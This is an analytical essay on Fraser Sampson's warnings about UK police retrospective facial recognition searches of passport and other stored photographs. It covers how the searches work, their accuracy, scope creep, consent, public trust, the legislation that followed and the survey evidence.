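# Fraser Sampson on retrospective facial recognition and police searches of passport photos

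## How police search stored photographs, and what Sampson's job was

Fraser Sampson is a British solicitor and former police officer who served as the UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner from March 2021 to October 2023. The commissioner is an independent official who reviews how police use biometrics, such as fingerprints and DNA, and public-space cameras. In Sampson's last year, ministers pressed police to use facial recognition more widely, and in October 2023 they proposed letting police search passport photographs for suspects. He warned about scope creep, the gradual use of data for purposes beyond its original one. He also warned about consent, because people provide passport photographs to travel, and about who authorises and checks such searches.

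### From a CCTV still to a name

Police searches of stored photographs are a form of retrospective facial recognition. After the event, police compare a face from a recorded image with stored photographs to suggest who the person is. The Metropolitan Police could do this from 2008 with its own custody images, which are photographs of people it has arrested, according to Noyes and Moreton in *Written evidence (NTL0026)*. A national version followed on the Police National Database, through which UK forces share intelligence. The Home Office, the interior ministry, published two documents on the same day that disagree about when the national search began. Its *Summary* (2025) of a laboratory test gives 2013, and its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) gives 2014. Forces now run about 25,000 searches a month on the database.

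A search begins with the probe image, the picture of the unknown person. It usually comes from CCTV, a phone, a dashcam, a video doorbell or social media, and an investigator passes it to a trained operator. Software finds the face in the picture and turns its features into a string of numbers called a template. It then compares this template with the template of every photograph in the database and gives each pair a similarity score. POST, Parliament's science and technology office, describes these steps in a 2026 briefing. The score measures how alike two templates are, not the probability that the two pictures show the same person.

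The search gives the operator a candidate list of the most similar stored faces, ranked by similarity score. One setting limits the number of faces on the list. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the algorithm behind the national search, assumed up to 200, though lists in practice may be shorter. Another setting, the threshold, is the minimum score a face needs to be included. Without a threshold, the list is always full, whoever is in the probe image.

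The operator then compares the faces by eye and either rejects them all or passes a match to the investigating officer, who looks again and should find separate evidence before acting, such as where the person was that day or whether a witness knows them. Under Home Office policy, the result is intelligence, a lead to follow up, and never evidence.

Practice is less consistent. HMICFRS, the official inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales, reported on retrospective searching in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, inspectors found that some investigators did not know a result was only intelligence, and some made too few further enquiries before acting on one. Users had also uploaded blurred pictures and pictures with several faces in them. The account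 gives no rates, only "some" and "a small number of cases", so it shows that the human check can fail but not how often.

The software is very accurate on good pictures. The National Physical Laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras and some police cadets, and added a custody-style picture of each to about 180,000 real custody images. It then searched that collection with other pictures of the same people. The right person was the top match in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The search pictures were in focus, with eyes open and the whole face large in the frame, but many CCTV stills are much poorer.

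### Live and operator-initiated facial recognition

Police use two other kinds of facial recognition. Live facial recognition compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist, which consists mainly of people wanted by the police or courts but can include missing or vulnerable people. When a face matches, the system alerts nearby officers, who decide whether to stop the person. It immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who does not match. By March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales used it. With operator-initiated facial recognition, an officer who is already dealing with someone uses a phone app to photograph them and check the picture against stored images, usually because the person cannot or will not give a name. South Wales and Gwent police use it, and the Metropolitan Police is trialling it.

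Live cameras scanned 4.6 million faces across England and Wales in 2024, POST reports, while police ran 252,798 retrospective searches. But each retrospective search goes through every image in the database, while a live scan checks one passer-by against a short watchlist. *Police use of facial recognition* (2025), a Home Office factsheet, gives accuracy figures for a watchlist of 10,000. If all the 2024 searches ran on the national database, retrospective recognition made roughly a hundred times as many comparisons as live recognition. The people whose stored photographs were searched had no camera van or street sign to notice.

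### Whose photographs they are

Sources give different figures for the size of the image sets, partly because they do not all count the same thing. The highest counts come from Quinn's 2025 news article, *UK Police Using Passports For ‘Secretive’ Facial Recognition Searches*, about research by the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch.

| Image set | Whose faces, and why the state has them | Reported size |
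|---|---|---|
| Police National Database | People whom police photographed in custody after an arrest | Over 16.5 million (POST, 2026); about 19 million (*Summary*, December 2025); about 20 million (Quinn, 2025) |
| Passports | People who sent a photograph with a British passport application | Over 45 million people (POST, 2026); over 58 million photographs (Quinn, 2025) |
| Immigration | People who applied for a visa, for other immigration permission or to the EU Settlement Scheme | About 92 million photographs (Quinn, 2025) |
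| Driving licences | Drivers on the licensing agency's records | Over 52 million records (Quinn, 2025) |

The passport figures may differ partly because some count people and others count photographs. The Home Office keeps passport images for 80 years, so someone who renews several times could have several on file. The immigration set contains more photographs than the UK has residents, presumably because many of the people in it stayed for a while and then left.

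The custody set includes many people who were never charged, because police photograph people on arrest. In a 2012 case known as RMC, a court told police that they could not keep pictures of people who had done nothing wrong. Sampson said in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Oral evidence* (2023) that there were probably still several million such records. Police and the Home Office had told him that the database could not delete records in bulk. Still, everyone in the custody set has been through a police station, whereas suspicion plays no part in how people enter the other three sets.

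Police search custody images themselves, but they have to ask Home Office staff to search passport and immigration photographs. The April 2026 version of the Home Office's *Handling facial image search requests from law enforcement organisations* requires at least two of those staff to confirm any match before sending the police a name.

### Why size matters: an illustration

Suppose, as an illustration that is not Sampson's own, that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. With the same software and error rate, the expected number of chance matches in a search is the number of images divided by a million. Searching 16.5 million custody images would produce about 17 chance matches on average, and searching 58 million passport photographs would produce 58. Searching 180,000 images, the size of the laboratory's test set, would produce an average of 0.18,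 with at least one chance match in roughly every sixth search.

One in a million is a plausible rate. The National Physical Laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in its set. At a threshold of 0.8, searches for Black people returned a wrong candidate 5.5% of the time, or about one false match in three million comparisons if every comparison carries the same risk. The figure was 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for White people. At a stricter threshold of 0.9 there were no false matches, but the search ranked the right person first only 91.9% of the time when that person was in the set. The Home Office *Summary* says the police setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches, so that setting must be looser than 0.9, and looser settings can produce false matches.

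Each of the 58 chance matches is only a possible entry on a list with a maximum length, not a wrongful accusation. If the right person is in the set and the picture is good, that person will almost always rank first, and the operator can compare the true face with the lookalikes. The operator passes on the face that fits, or none, and the investigator still needs other evidence before anyone makes an arrest. Most of the 58 will never learn that a stranger glanced at their photograph. That glance intrudes on their privacy, but the intrusion is small compared with a visit from the police.

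If the right person is not in the set, every face on the list is wrong, and the operator has no true match to compare them with. The list shows the closest lookalikes out of 58 million, and the larger the set, the closer the best of them will look. The operator has to reject them all, perhaps using a blurred probe image. Choosing one by mistake implicates someone who only resembles the suspect, while the person in the CCTV remains unidentified.

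Adding passport photographs makes it more likely that the right person is in the database, since far more people have held a passport than have been through custody. It also adds many more lookalikes for searches where the right person is missing. An empty result is weak evidence too, and the Home Office guidance warns that "no match" does not mean the person's photograph is absent from the database.

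### What Sampson could and could not do

Sampson had worked in policing before he took the job. He joined West Yorkshire Police when he left school, he recalled in *Appointment of Professor Fraser Sampson* (Sampson, 2021). He was an officer there and in the British Transport Police between 1982 and 1996, according to UKAuthority's *Fraser Sampson made biometrics and surveillance camera commissioner*, and later held senior executive posts with police, fire and crime commissioners in Yorkshire. In between, he became a solicitor specialising in policing law.

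The official notice, *New Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner appointed*, explains that Sampson's new post replaced two part-time commissioners, one for biometrics and one for surveillance cameras, and left the statutory responsibilities of both unchanged. The biometrics role covered the whole UK, although Scotland has its own commissioner for ordinary police work, and the camera role covered England and Wales.

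Stored photographs of faces did not fit well into either of Sampson's roles. He told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2023 that, in policing, the government confines "biometrics" to fingerprints and DNA, which have detailed rules on how long police may keep them. Photographs have no equivalent rules. His camera role rested on a code of practice for police and local authorities. Courts can take the code into account, but there is no penalty for ignoring it.

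Asked about his powers, Sampson said he had very few. The only one he called real concerned national security. Police sometimes keep the fingerprints and DNA of people with no convictions because intelligence suggests a threat, and every such decision went to him. If it failed the legal test he could order deletion. He saw 50 or 60 of these a month and nearly all of them stood, sometimes after he had pushed back. One chief officer's reasoning had cited a person's "clear and strong faith", and Sampson returned it with the observation that people are entitled to one. (Chief officers also had to apply to him to keep the fingerprints and DNA of certain people they had arrested but not prosecuted.)

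For everything else, he said, "I just have my voice". He could visit forces, inspect what they kept, report to Parliament and write letters, which he published as soon as he sent them so that nobody could pressure him over the wording. The Home Office provided his staff of seven. Forces generally answered his questions about biometrics, but they knew there was no "or else" if they didn't. By then a bill before Parliament would have scrapped the camera code and with it half of his job, and he had agreed to stay on while Parliament considered it. He could object to passport searches but had no power to stop them.

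In May 2021, two months into the post, Sampson told the Financial Times that police use of AI was "inevitable" and that he opposed outright bans on police facial recognition, which he feared some countries would adopt under the European Commission's draft AI rules. He wanted the law to leave discretion to the people making the decisions. The newspaper presented him as the opposite of Paul Wiles, the previous Biometrics Commissioner, who wanted police use of biometrics regulated. Biometric Update, which reported the interview in *UK Commissioner defends face biometrics use by police as practical necessity*, thought the contrast was overdone, since Wiles had not supported blanket bans either.

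Nearly two years later, Sampson told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that police should make much more use of software that compares faces in footage of known crimes with those of known offenders. The difficulty he foresaw was practical, because the software would produce names faster than investigators could follow them up.

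## Scope creep: from travel document to police search

Scope creep usually happens over several decisions, with each new use of the data looking like a small addition to the last. Sampson called it "mission creep" in his *Commissioner for the Retention and Use of Biometric Material Annual Report* (2023), where he applied the term to the spread of surveillance functions in general and to the cameras that read vehicle number plates. Later that year he described the same process when he spoke about passport photographs, but he used neither term in the remarks that reporters printed. "Scope creep" is therefore a fair summary of his view rather than his own term.

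The number-plate camera system, which dates from 1976, is a good example. According to Computer Weekly's *Police tech needs clear legal rules, says biometrics regulator*, Sampson thought it could now do far more than its designers intended, such as monitoring the habits and associations of a car's passengers as well as its driver. He complained that no firm legal framework limited its uses, though he did not criticise how police used it.

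### Trawling, and the search for witnesses

Sampson's annual report reached Parliament in February 2023, eight months before the passport proposal. In it, he wrote that policing was changing from humans looking for other humans into an automated, industrial process, which some people had called "a move from line fishing to deep ocean trawling". He applied the comparison to live facial recognition, where software might pick people out in a street or a station and leave them to prove who they were.

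The trawling metaphor suits searches of stored photographs rather better. A detective who compares a suspect's face with one picture checks one person, whereas a database search starts with everyone in the database and discards all but a few. But a trawler hauls up whatever is in its way, while the software discards nearly everyone without any person seeing their face, so the metaphor is apt for people who end up on a candidate list and exaggerated for the rest.

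Sampson also objected to using facial recognition to find "potential witnesses", except after a terrorist attack or a natural disaster. In other cases, he thought it would be "a new and somewhat sinister development" for police to track people whom an algorithm had placed at an event, identify them from a national database and "invite" them to say what they saw. He quoted Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, who had warned that everyone would become an involuntary participant in a permanent police identity parade.

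Sampson was criticising guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, that allowed police to put witnesses on a watchlist. He had cited the wrong guidance, because it covered live recognition and he was describing a retrospective search, in which police match faces from an event with a national database. The Labour MP Jess Phillips later asked Chris Philp, the policing minister, whether police could search for witnesses retrospectively. In his written answer, *Criminal Justice Bill* (2024), Philp said that police might need to find people whom they reasonably suspected of having important information. He cited the same live guidance, with its "high" standard for including someone and its example of witnesses to a knife attack, but no guidance on retrospective searches.

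Philp's formal reply to the annual report, *Government's response to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's 2021 to 2022* report (2023), was mostly about fingerprints and DNA. He wrote one sentence on new technology, agreeing that police should exploit it "in a way which maintains public trust". He did not mention trawling or witnesses.

### October 2023

At a fringe event of the Conservative Party conference, Philp said he would ask forces to search the passport database as well as custody images, "not just for shoplifting, but for crime generally". He said they should start now, searching each database separately. Within two years he hoped to have a new data platform on which an officer could "press one button" and search them all. Computer Weekly asked the Home Office whether this was official policy or Philp's personal view (*Policing minister wants to use UK passport data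 in facial recognition*). A spokesperson replied that the department was working towards "seamless searching of relevant images" where that was necessary and proportionate, which did not answer the question.

Sampson answered the same week, in the BBC's *Police access to passport photos 'risks public trust'*. He said police should avoid giving people the impression that they were in a "digital line-up". The state had good photographs of much of the population, he said, because people had to supply them to drive or travel abroad. He saw "a significant risk of disproportionality and of damaging public trust" if the state routinely ran all of them against pictures from every suspected crime "simply because it can".

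As a further reason, he told Computer Weekly that combining the photographs with driver records and number-plate logs gives the state a "hugely intrusive and sprawling visibility of citizens". Each database is fairly limited on its own. A passport photograph puts a name to a face, a driver record can add an address, and a number-plate log shows where a car has been. If an officer can search them together, a still from a shop camera might lead to a record of someone's journeys. This danger exists even when the software makes no mistakes, and it gets worse as the software improves.

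On 29 October the government published Philp's *Letter to police on AI-enabled facial recognition searches*, addressed to chief constables and police and crime commissioners. He encouraged "routine use" of retrospective recognition "across the entire range of crimes", but the database he named was the Police National Database. He wrote that with a concerted effort forces could double their searches by May 2024, to more than 200,000. Within a month, the public request had changed from searching passports to searching custody images more often. Philp did not mention passports, and the closest he came was a passage about £17.5 million for a system that might one day search "all databases of images the police can access". It is hard to say whether that included passport photographs, since police could access them only through the Home Office.

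### The argument, and what can be said against it

Sampson's October remarks amount to an argument, though he never set it out formally. The state collected these photographs for another purpose and nearly everyone in them is beyond reasonable suspicion, so searching them routinely because the technology makes it possible risks a greater intrusion than the crimes justify. While Sampson spoke of a risk, Karen Yeung, who works on law and technology at Birmingham Law School, told Computer Weekly that routine searches for shoplifters and burglars would fail the legal tests of necessity and proportionality.

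Nobody seriously disputes why the Home Office originally held passport photographs. The Home Office (2026) tells staff that it holds them to maintain a secure passport system and border security, and for purposes ancillary to issuing and cancelling passports. But public bodies often reuse data. Police should justify using it for a new purpose, and sometimes they can. They already obtain driver records for inquiries unrelated to driving by making a case to the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA). It would be odd to refuse them those records in a kidnapping case because the driver provided the information only to be able to drive.

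The innocence of most passport holders is a weaker objection to these searches than it sounds, because any inquiry without a suspect takes in people who did nothing. Officers who knock on every door in a street, or watch footage of a hundred shoppers, examine each person more closely than software comparing templates does. But a house-to-house inquiry covers one street, whereas a passport search covers tens of millions of people and police can repeat it with almost no effort. European human rights law also gives weight to innocence. In *S and Marper v UK* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that English police had violated the right to privacy by keeping DNA from people who had not been convicted. The ruling doesn't decide whether a passport search is lawful, because it concerned what police keep, and the Passport Office holds its photographs anyway.

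The argument therefore depends mostly on the words "routinely" and "because it can". The government can fairly reply that it has never defended searching for its own sake, and that each search is meant to follow a particular crime. Sampson himself supplied a stronger objection when he said, as quoted by Computer Weekly, that there was "no question" that biometric surveillance could help protect fundamental rights, including the right to life and freedom from degrading treatment. Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights bans torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, and British courts have read into it a duty to investigate serious violence properly. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the Metropolitan Police had breached Article 3 by its failures in investigating John Worboys, a taxi driver who drugged and sexually assaulted women passengers.

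If police have a clear picture of a rapist and a database that probably contains his face, they may therefore have to explain why they did not search it. In the remarks quoted, Sampson does not say that police have a duty to use the software. In the foreword to his annual report, though, he warned that anyone who denied police a technology had better be "very sure of their ground", because they would share the responsibility if they were wrong. In the *Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's annual report 2022 to 2023*, he called himself "a firm advocate for the appropriate use of facial matching". Article 3 supports searches after grave crimes but not after an ordinary theft, so it does not answer his objection to routine searches.

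### Four cases

In a murder case, CCTV might show the killer clearly while a search of the Police National Database finds no match. The killer may never have been arrested, but just over 86% of the public held a passport at the 2021 census, so a search of passport photos has a good chance of finding the right person. Even though all Sampson's premises about the photographs are true here, the search still looks proportionate, because the crime is so serious and police have already tried the narrower database. The main risk, as usual with a large set, is that the killer is not in it.

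Philp was speaking in the context of shoplifting, where a search is much harder to justify. For a single theft, the search is as intrusive as in the murder case, and the benefit is small. The lack of a name may not even be what stops police from acting. The Co-op told the same party conference that police had failed to attend more than 70% of the serious retail crimes it reported, whatever evidence was available. Persistent thieves are also more likely than most people to be in the custody set already. A search is easier to justify if the thief attacks staff (the Co-op counted more than 900 assaults in eight months) or steals from the same shops every week. The Home Office's *Code of Practice for the Application of Driver Licensing Data*, a 2026 draft, makes a similar distinction for driver records. It advises that using them may be proportionate for serious crime and not for minor damage,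 but that officers should consider the circumstances if repeated damage is costing local shopkeepers money.

A search of passport photos can't tell police where a missing child is, though this sounds like the easiest case for allowing one. Police usually know the child's name already and have a photograph from the parents. A search could help them identify an unknown adult seen leading the child away, or a child they have found who can't or won't give a name. The first use is a search for a suspect in a potentially grave crime. The second involves no suspicion, but children's faces change quickly, so an old passport photo may not match well.

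When police use facial recognition to identify a body, they are not looking for a suspect, so a false match is likely to do little harm to the person wrongly matched. The worst likely mistake is a visit to the wrong family, which would be dreadful, but DNA or dental records can prevent it. A passport gallery is useful here because it contains people who have never had anything to do with the police, which is also what troubled Sampson. The software may fail to match a face altered by death or injury.

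Each of these searches would compare the unknown face with the same millions of photographs. They differ in the harm at stake, whether a narrower method would do, and how often police would want to repeat them. Sampson's argument is therefore persuasive against searches for Philp's "crime generally" but weak against an occasional search in a grave case, so a total ban would need a different argument.

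### The searches that took place

Police had been searching passport photographs since at least 2019. In January 2024, Wilding and Hymas published Home Office figures in *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database* that showed 391 searches over five years. Police made more than 300 of them in the first nine months of 2023, before Philp's speech. Over two-thirds of the territorial forces in England, Wales and Scotland made at least one search that year, and the Metropolitan Police made almost a third of the total.

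Later releases gave different numbers. Privacy International's *Revealed*, published in August 2025, reports 417 passport searches by 31 forces in 2023, based on figures that Big Brother Watch had obtained. Wilding and Boffey reported more than a thousand over two years in *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars*.

| Source | Period | Passport searches | Immigration searches |
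|---|---|---|---|
| Wilding and Hymas | Five years, ending around September 2023 | 391 | 11, all in 2023 |
| Privacy International | 2020 | 2 | No figure |
| Privacy International | 2023 | 417 | 16 |
| Privacy International | 2024 | 377, January to October | 102 |
| Privacy International | January to mid-May 2025 | No figure | 34 |
| Wilding and Boffey | Two years before publication in 2025 | More than 1,000 | Up to 110 requests in 2024 |

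Most of the differences arise because the figures cover different periods. The figure of 391 stops about three-quarters of the way through 2023, while 417 covers the whole year. This probably also explains why immigration searches for 2023 appear as both 11 and 16. The two-year total of more than a thousand may include forces that are not among the 31, as well as the last months of 2024. For immigration in 2024, one figure counts searches and the other counts requests, which the Home Office can refuse.

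Campaigners said passport searches had "skyrocketed", and they did rise from 2 to 417. But most of the rise came before Philp asked for more searches, and the rate hardly changed afterwards, averaging about 35 a month in 2023 and 38 in the first ten months of 2024. Immigration searches rose from 16 to 102, then ran slightly below the 2024 rate in early 2025. The largest increase in number was in searches of custody images on the Police National Database, which almost doubled in 2024 from 138,720 the year before. That met the request in Philp's letter, but there is little sign in the figures that police did what he asked at the conference.

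The Home Office told Wilding and Hymas that passport searches were only for the most serious offences, and it has since denied that they cover shoplifting, burglary or theft. A later minister told Parliament that examples included sexual and violent offences, serious and organised crime, and national security (Jones, 2026, *Passports*). She did not mention missing people or unidentified bodies, though she did not say the list was complete. The Metropolitan Police said its searches had helped with investigations including murder, rape and assault.

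The published counts don't give the offences behind the searches, so they can't confirm the claim, but they do make it plausible. In 2023 police made one passport search for every 333 searches of the Police National Database, and they would need to make many more if they were using passport photographs to identify shoplifters. On this evidence the scope creep was real but small, since police had begun to use travel photographs in criminal investigations but did not yet do so routinely.

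The one-button platform had not appeared by October 2025 either, when Philp's two-year timetable ended. Wilding and Boffey reported that the Home Office and police were building a national system called the Strategic Facial Matcher, able to search databases including custody images and immigration records. In December 2025, the government was still asking the public whether police should be able to search passport and driving-licence databases. If police are allowed to, and a search takes seconds instead of requiring a request to another department, the low numbers from 2023 and 2024 will be a poor guide to future use.

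### Driving licences

Legislation has gone further on police access to driving-licence photographs. In 2023 the Conservative government proposed wider access to licence records in its Criminal Justice Bill. Philp, quoted by Big Brother Watch, said this would let police "do a facial recognition search". The bill never became law. Labour brought back an almost identical clause in February 2025, but the Home Office said it was "incorrect" to read it as a power to use facial recognition, according to GB News' *New driving law could see millions of motorists' information handed over*.

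Baroness Doocey, a Liberal Democrat peer, tested that assurance in March 2026 with an amendment to ban facial searches of the licence database. She argued that ministers should have no difficulty supporting her if they had no such purpose, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). Lord Pannick, a crossbench peer, replied that the clause did not itself allow such searches, because ministers would first have to make regulations, and Parliament could judge the balance between privacy and policing then. The Conservative Lord Davies of Gower objected that a ban on one database might deprive investigators of valuable images. Peers rejected the amendment by 123 votes to 40, according to Biometric Update's *UK Lords reject bid to block police facial recognition searches*.

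The clause is now section 154 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Once regulations are in force, it will let police look up driver records automatically for general policing purposes, rather than only for road traffic matters. The regulations and the accompanying code are still drafts. Police chiefs have told a parliamentary committee that they want to use the photographs for facial recognition, and the Lords declined to rule it out.

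The government also plans a wider law on facial recognition but has yet to put the bill before Parliament. The Home Office announced the plans in November 2026 in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). It said police use must be proportionate, with the technology "only used when officers believe wanted people could be present in an area". That test makes sense for a camera in a shopping street but doesn't help decide when police may search a photograph that someone sent in with a passport or licence application. William Webster, the present commissioner, welcomed the plans, but in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asked how necessity and proportionality would be measured.

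## Consent: what passport holders agreed to, and public trust

Police could show that a search is necessary and proportionate without asking the people whose photos it covers. Many objectors think those people should have had a say, but they use "consent" in two senses. One is a person's agreement to a particular use of their photo. The other comes from "policing by consent", the British principle that police authority rests on public approval. That approval is collective, so a suspect can't avoid arrest by withholding it. Someone can also approve of the police and still object to what they do with her passport photo.

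### What an applicant agrees to

Sampson told the BBC that the state's photographs of drivers and passport holders were "required and given as a condition of" being allowed to drive or go abroad. The word "required" suggests he thought people had little choice, and he didn't say they had consented. An applicant supplies a photograph to get a passport and can't agree to some uses of it while refusing others. If she refuses to supply a photograph, she can't go abroad.

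UK data protection law defines consent as agreement that is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Applying for a passport falls well short of consenting to police searches under that definition. The state could ask for real consent by adding an optional box to the form, but a murderer would leave it blank. Police in Leicestershire faced a similar problem in 1987, when they asked thousands of local men to volunteer samples for the first mass DNA screening. The killer, Colin Pitchfork, persuaded a colleague to give blood in his place.

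After he left office, Sampson accepted in a book chapter, *Policing, AI and the New Surveillance Relationship* (2025), that little if anything between citizen and state relies on express consent. He added that outside law enforcement, facial recognition is so intrusive that only express, informed and freely given consent can make it lawful. That overstates the law, which allows other grounds, such as substantial public interest. When he wrote the chapter, Sampson was on the board of Facewatch, which supplies facial recognition to shops. Facewatch could hardly operate if consent were required, because few shoplifters would consent to being put on a watchlist.

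### Whether police need consent

The main rules are in section 35 of the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which lets police process personal data if the person has consented or if the processing is necessary for a law enforcement task. Face matching faces a stricter test because it uses biometric data to identify people. Without consent, it must be "strictly necessary" and meet one of several listed conditions, such as being needed for the administration of justice. Whether or not the person consents, police must have a written policy on how they handle biometric data.

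The law does not require consent, and in practice the state seldom relies on it. The Home Office's *Appropriate policy document* reserves it for "rare cases". The Home Office bases passport searches on common law and the Royal Prerogative, the powers that ministers inherited from the Crown and can use without an act of Parliament. For immigration photographs, it relies on a 1999 act and two sets of regulations, according to the September 2025 Home Office guidance. Under that guidance, police must first try every less intrusive way of identifying the person. Staff must also accept that a search could affect the privacy of everyone in the database, including people it doesn't match.

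Applicants' expectations still have some legal weight. Processing has to be fair as well as lawful, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says this generally rules out uses that are "unduly detrimental, unexpected or misleading". The ICO also advises police to be open about what they do, where appropriate, in keeping with people's reasonable expectations. A strictly necessary search can therefore still be open to challenge because nobody told passport holders it might happen.

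In its December 2025 consultation, the Home Office said that explicit consent affects how far a search intrudes on privacy. So does whether the state acquired the data for another purpose, and it gave passport applications as an example. On this approach, police can search without consent, but they need a better reason to do so. That seems about right, since a murderer with a passport could otherwise block the search by refusing consent.

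### Plastow, Porter and Big Brother Watch

Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, criticised Philp's plan much more harshly than Sampson did. In *Commissioner responds to statement by Policing Minister for England and Wales*, he called the proposal "egregious" and "unethical and potentially unlawful". He wrote that law-abiding people had given their photographs "voluntarily" for a specific purpose, and that routinely running them against images from low-level crime scenes was "neither proportionate nor strictly necessary". He said this would also conflict with the code of practice that the Scottish Parliament had approved. He also objected that Philp had made plans for UK databases without consulting the devolved nations, which supply some of the data and help fund the databases.

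Plastow describes passport holders as giving their photographs "voluntarily", while Sampson describes them as "required" to. The state would be breaking an understanding with people if they volunteered their photographs, and exploiting a demand they couldn't refuse if they had no real choice. Sampson's word describes a passport application better, but Plastow's legal point doesn't depend on the choice of word. The statutory test is strict necessity, and it would be hard to show that routine searches for shoplifters meet it. Plastow was objecting to routine use, so his statement doesn't settle whether police may search the photographs after a murder.

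Tony Porter, Sampson's predecessor as surveillance camera commissioner and a former assistant chief constable, told Wilding and Hymas that it was "problematic" for police to search passport data without the holders' prior knowledge or consent. The government could fairly easily tell applicants about the searches in a sentence on the application form, but applicants would still have no way to refuse.

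Big Brother Watch objects mainly to the lack of parliamentary approval. Madeleine Stone, its senior advocacy officer, told the same reporters that there was "no clear legal basis" for the technology and called for "a democratic, lawful approach". Big Brother Watch's *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) also says that facial recognition has spread without specific legislation. The Conservative MP David Davis, quoted by Privacy International, accused the Home Office of acting "without the knowledge or permission of Parliament". A vote in Parliament would give the searches collective approval, but it wouldn't mean that any particular passport holder had agreed. The government maintains that existing law is sufficient, but admitted in the consultation that the framework is "complicated and difficult to understand".

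### Trust as an "essential input"

Sampson's second argument is about the public as a whole. In Computer Weekly's *Outgoing police tech watchdog warns of declining oversight*, a late 2023 interview, he complained that officials saw public trust as a "desired outcome" of new technology when it should be an "essential input". Where policing depends on consent, he said, nobody can run such a system successfully without building trust first. In closed meetings about the government's facial recognition plans, he had found a "profound tone deafness" among decision-makers.

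Sampson's reasoning was partly practical. He thought facial recognition could help police find missing people, locate terror suspects and catch users of child abuse websites, but that police might lose those benefits by using it in more controversial settings. In the same way, an outcry over passport searches in shoplifting cases could lead Parliament to ban them in murder cases too. The regulator, the ICO, has since made a similar argument in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), that facial recognition can remain a mainstay of policing only with public trust.

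It is hard to ask people to trust a system before it exists, because they can't easily judge it. Sampson later partly conceded this in his August 2025 Biometric Update column, *From Notting Hill to Denmark Hill*, where he wrote that there was "no substitute for operational wins" in showing what the technology could do. His example was a live facial recognition case in south London involving a convicted paedophile whom a court had barred from contact with young children. He still doubted that it would work to build ever-smarter systems and tell citizens the systems were good for them. Two months later, in *Transplanting biometrics in police CCTV may create Frankenstein effect*, he described the recent police case for accountable use as "convincing and consistent".

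These positions are compatible if police begin with uses that most people already support and use the results to build trust before going further. For passport photographs, that would mean searching them after very serious crimes and showing the public the results before building Philp's single button. Sampson's later columns are friendlier to the technology than his 2023 interview. By then he was a director of a company that sells it, which he disclosed, though he had opposed bans on police use since 2021.

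Sampson's book chapter develops the argument into three tests: what is technologically possible, what is legally permissible and what society finds acceptable. He had introduced them a year earlier in a column (*Remote biometric surveillance and policing*). Officials tend to ask what is stopping the police if the technology works and the law allows it, and Sampson answers that they have left out the third test. A passport search is plainly possible and sometimes lawful, so much of the disagreement is about acceptability. He does not assume that the public is hostile. In *Policing and facial recognition*, published in October 2024, he called retrospective recognition "in many ways" the least contentious use of the technology.

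### "Nothing to hide" and the chilling effect

Sampson rejects the common reply that people who have done nothing wrong have nothing to fear. He told Computer Weekly that anyone who offers this as a defence has "completely missed the point". In the chapter, he finds the same assumption in a 2020 speech by Cressida Dick, then head of the Metropolitan Police. She said that concern about her own image and those of her "fellow law-abiding citizens" felt much smaller than the public's expectation of being kept safe from a knife attack.

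He gives six reasons for rejecting the argument. It makes citizens prove their innocence. It treats whatever the database shows as true, and when the database is wrong, the person has to discredit the whole system. An innocent defendant may decide that pleading guilty is safest. Police may take the objection itself as a sign of guilt. And nobody defines "wrong", so its meaning can change after people have accepted the surveillance.

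Some of these reasons apply only weakly to passport searches. People in the database have to prove something only if the software and then the staff pick out their face, and a false guilty plea is unlikely because a match is only intelligence. The concern that the rules may change applies much more strongly. Images stay on file for 80 years, so a baby photographed for a first passport in 2026 could still be in the database in 2106, and her parents can't know what the police will be looking for by then.

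Sampson also considers why people who happily install video doorbells and unlock their phones with their faces might object when police use similar technology. He writes that customers can opt out or limit what they share with a company, but have no such choice with the police. He says facial recognition is "no more 'just' photography than DNA profiling is 'just' chemistry", and rejects the claim that police are merely extending their old power to take pictures.

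His other worry was the chilling effect, in which people avoid things they are entitled to do because they believe the state may be watching. He told Computer Weekly that the authorities were largely relying on this effect, hoping people "might behave". The Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence had told MPs that the force publicised its cameras before the King's Coronation partly as a deterrent. Such publicity might also deter peaceful protesters. Sampson said of the passport plan that if people felt the intrusion as a chilling effect, "you've got to question whether that is proportionate".

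The evidence for a chilling effect concerns live facial recognition cameras. In the Home Office's *Public attitudes to police use of facial recognition technology* (2025), 17% of respondents said they would consider avoiding an area where police were using live facial recognition, or spending less time there, and 4% would avoid it completely. Two-thirds said it would make no difference, and 8% would be more willing to go. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour and may not act as they said. A passport search involves no camera van that people could avoid, so any chilling effect would have to work differently. It is plausible, for instance, that someone who has never been arrested might stay away from a demonstration because police could now put a name to her face in the footage, but the survey didn't test this.

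### What the surveys asked

The most relevant survey is the ICO's, which in February 2025 asked 3,216 people across the UK how comfortable they would be with police comparing footage with images from various sources. Of these, 76% were at least somewhat comfortable with police using mugshots, and 72% with immigration records. The figures for passports and driving licences were 68% and 67%, according to the Home Office consultation. Sampson and Plastow distinguish sharply between people whom police have arrested and people who applied for a travel document, but the survey found a difference of only eight percentage points between comfort with the use of mugshots and of passport photos.

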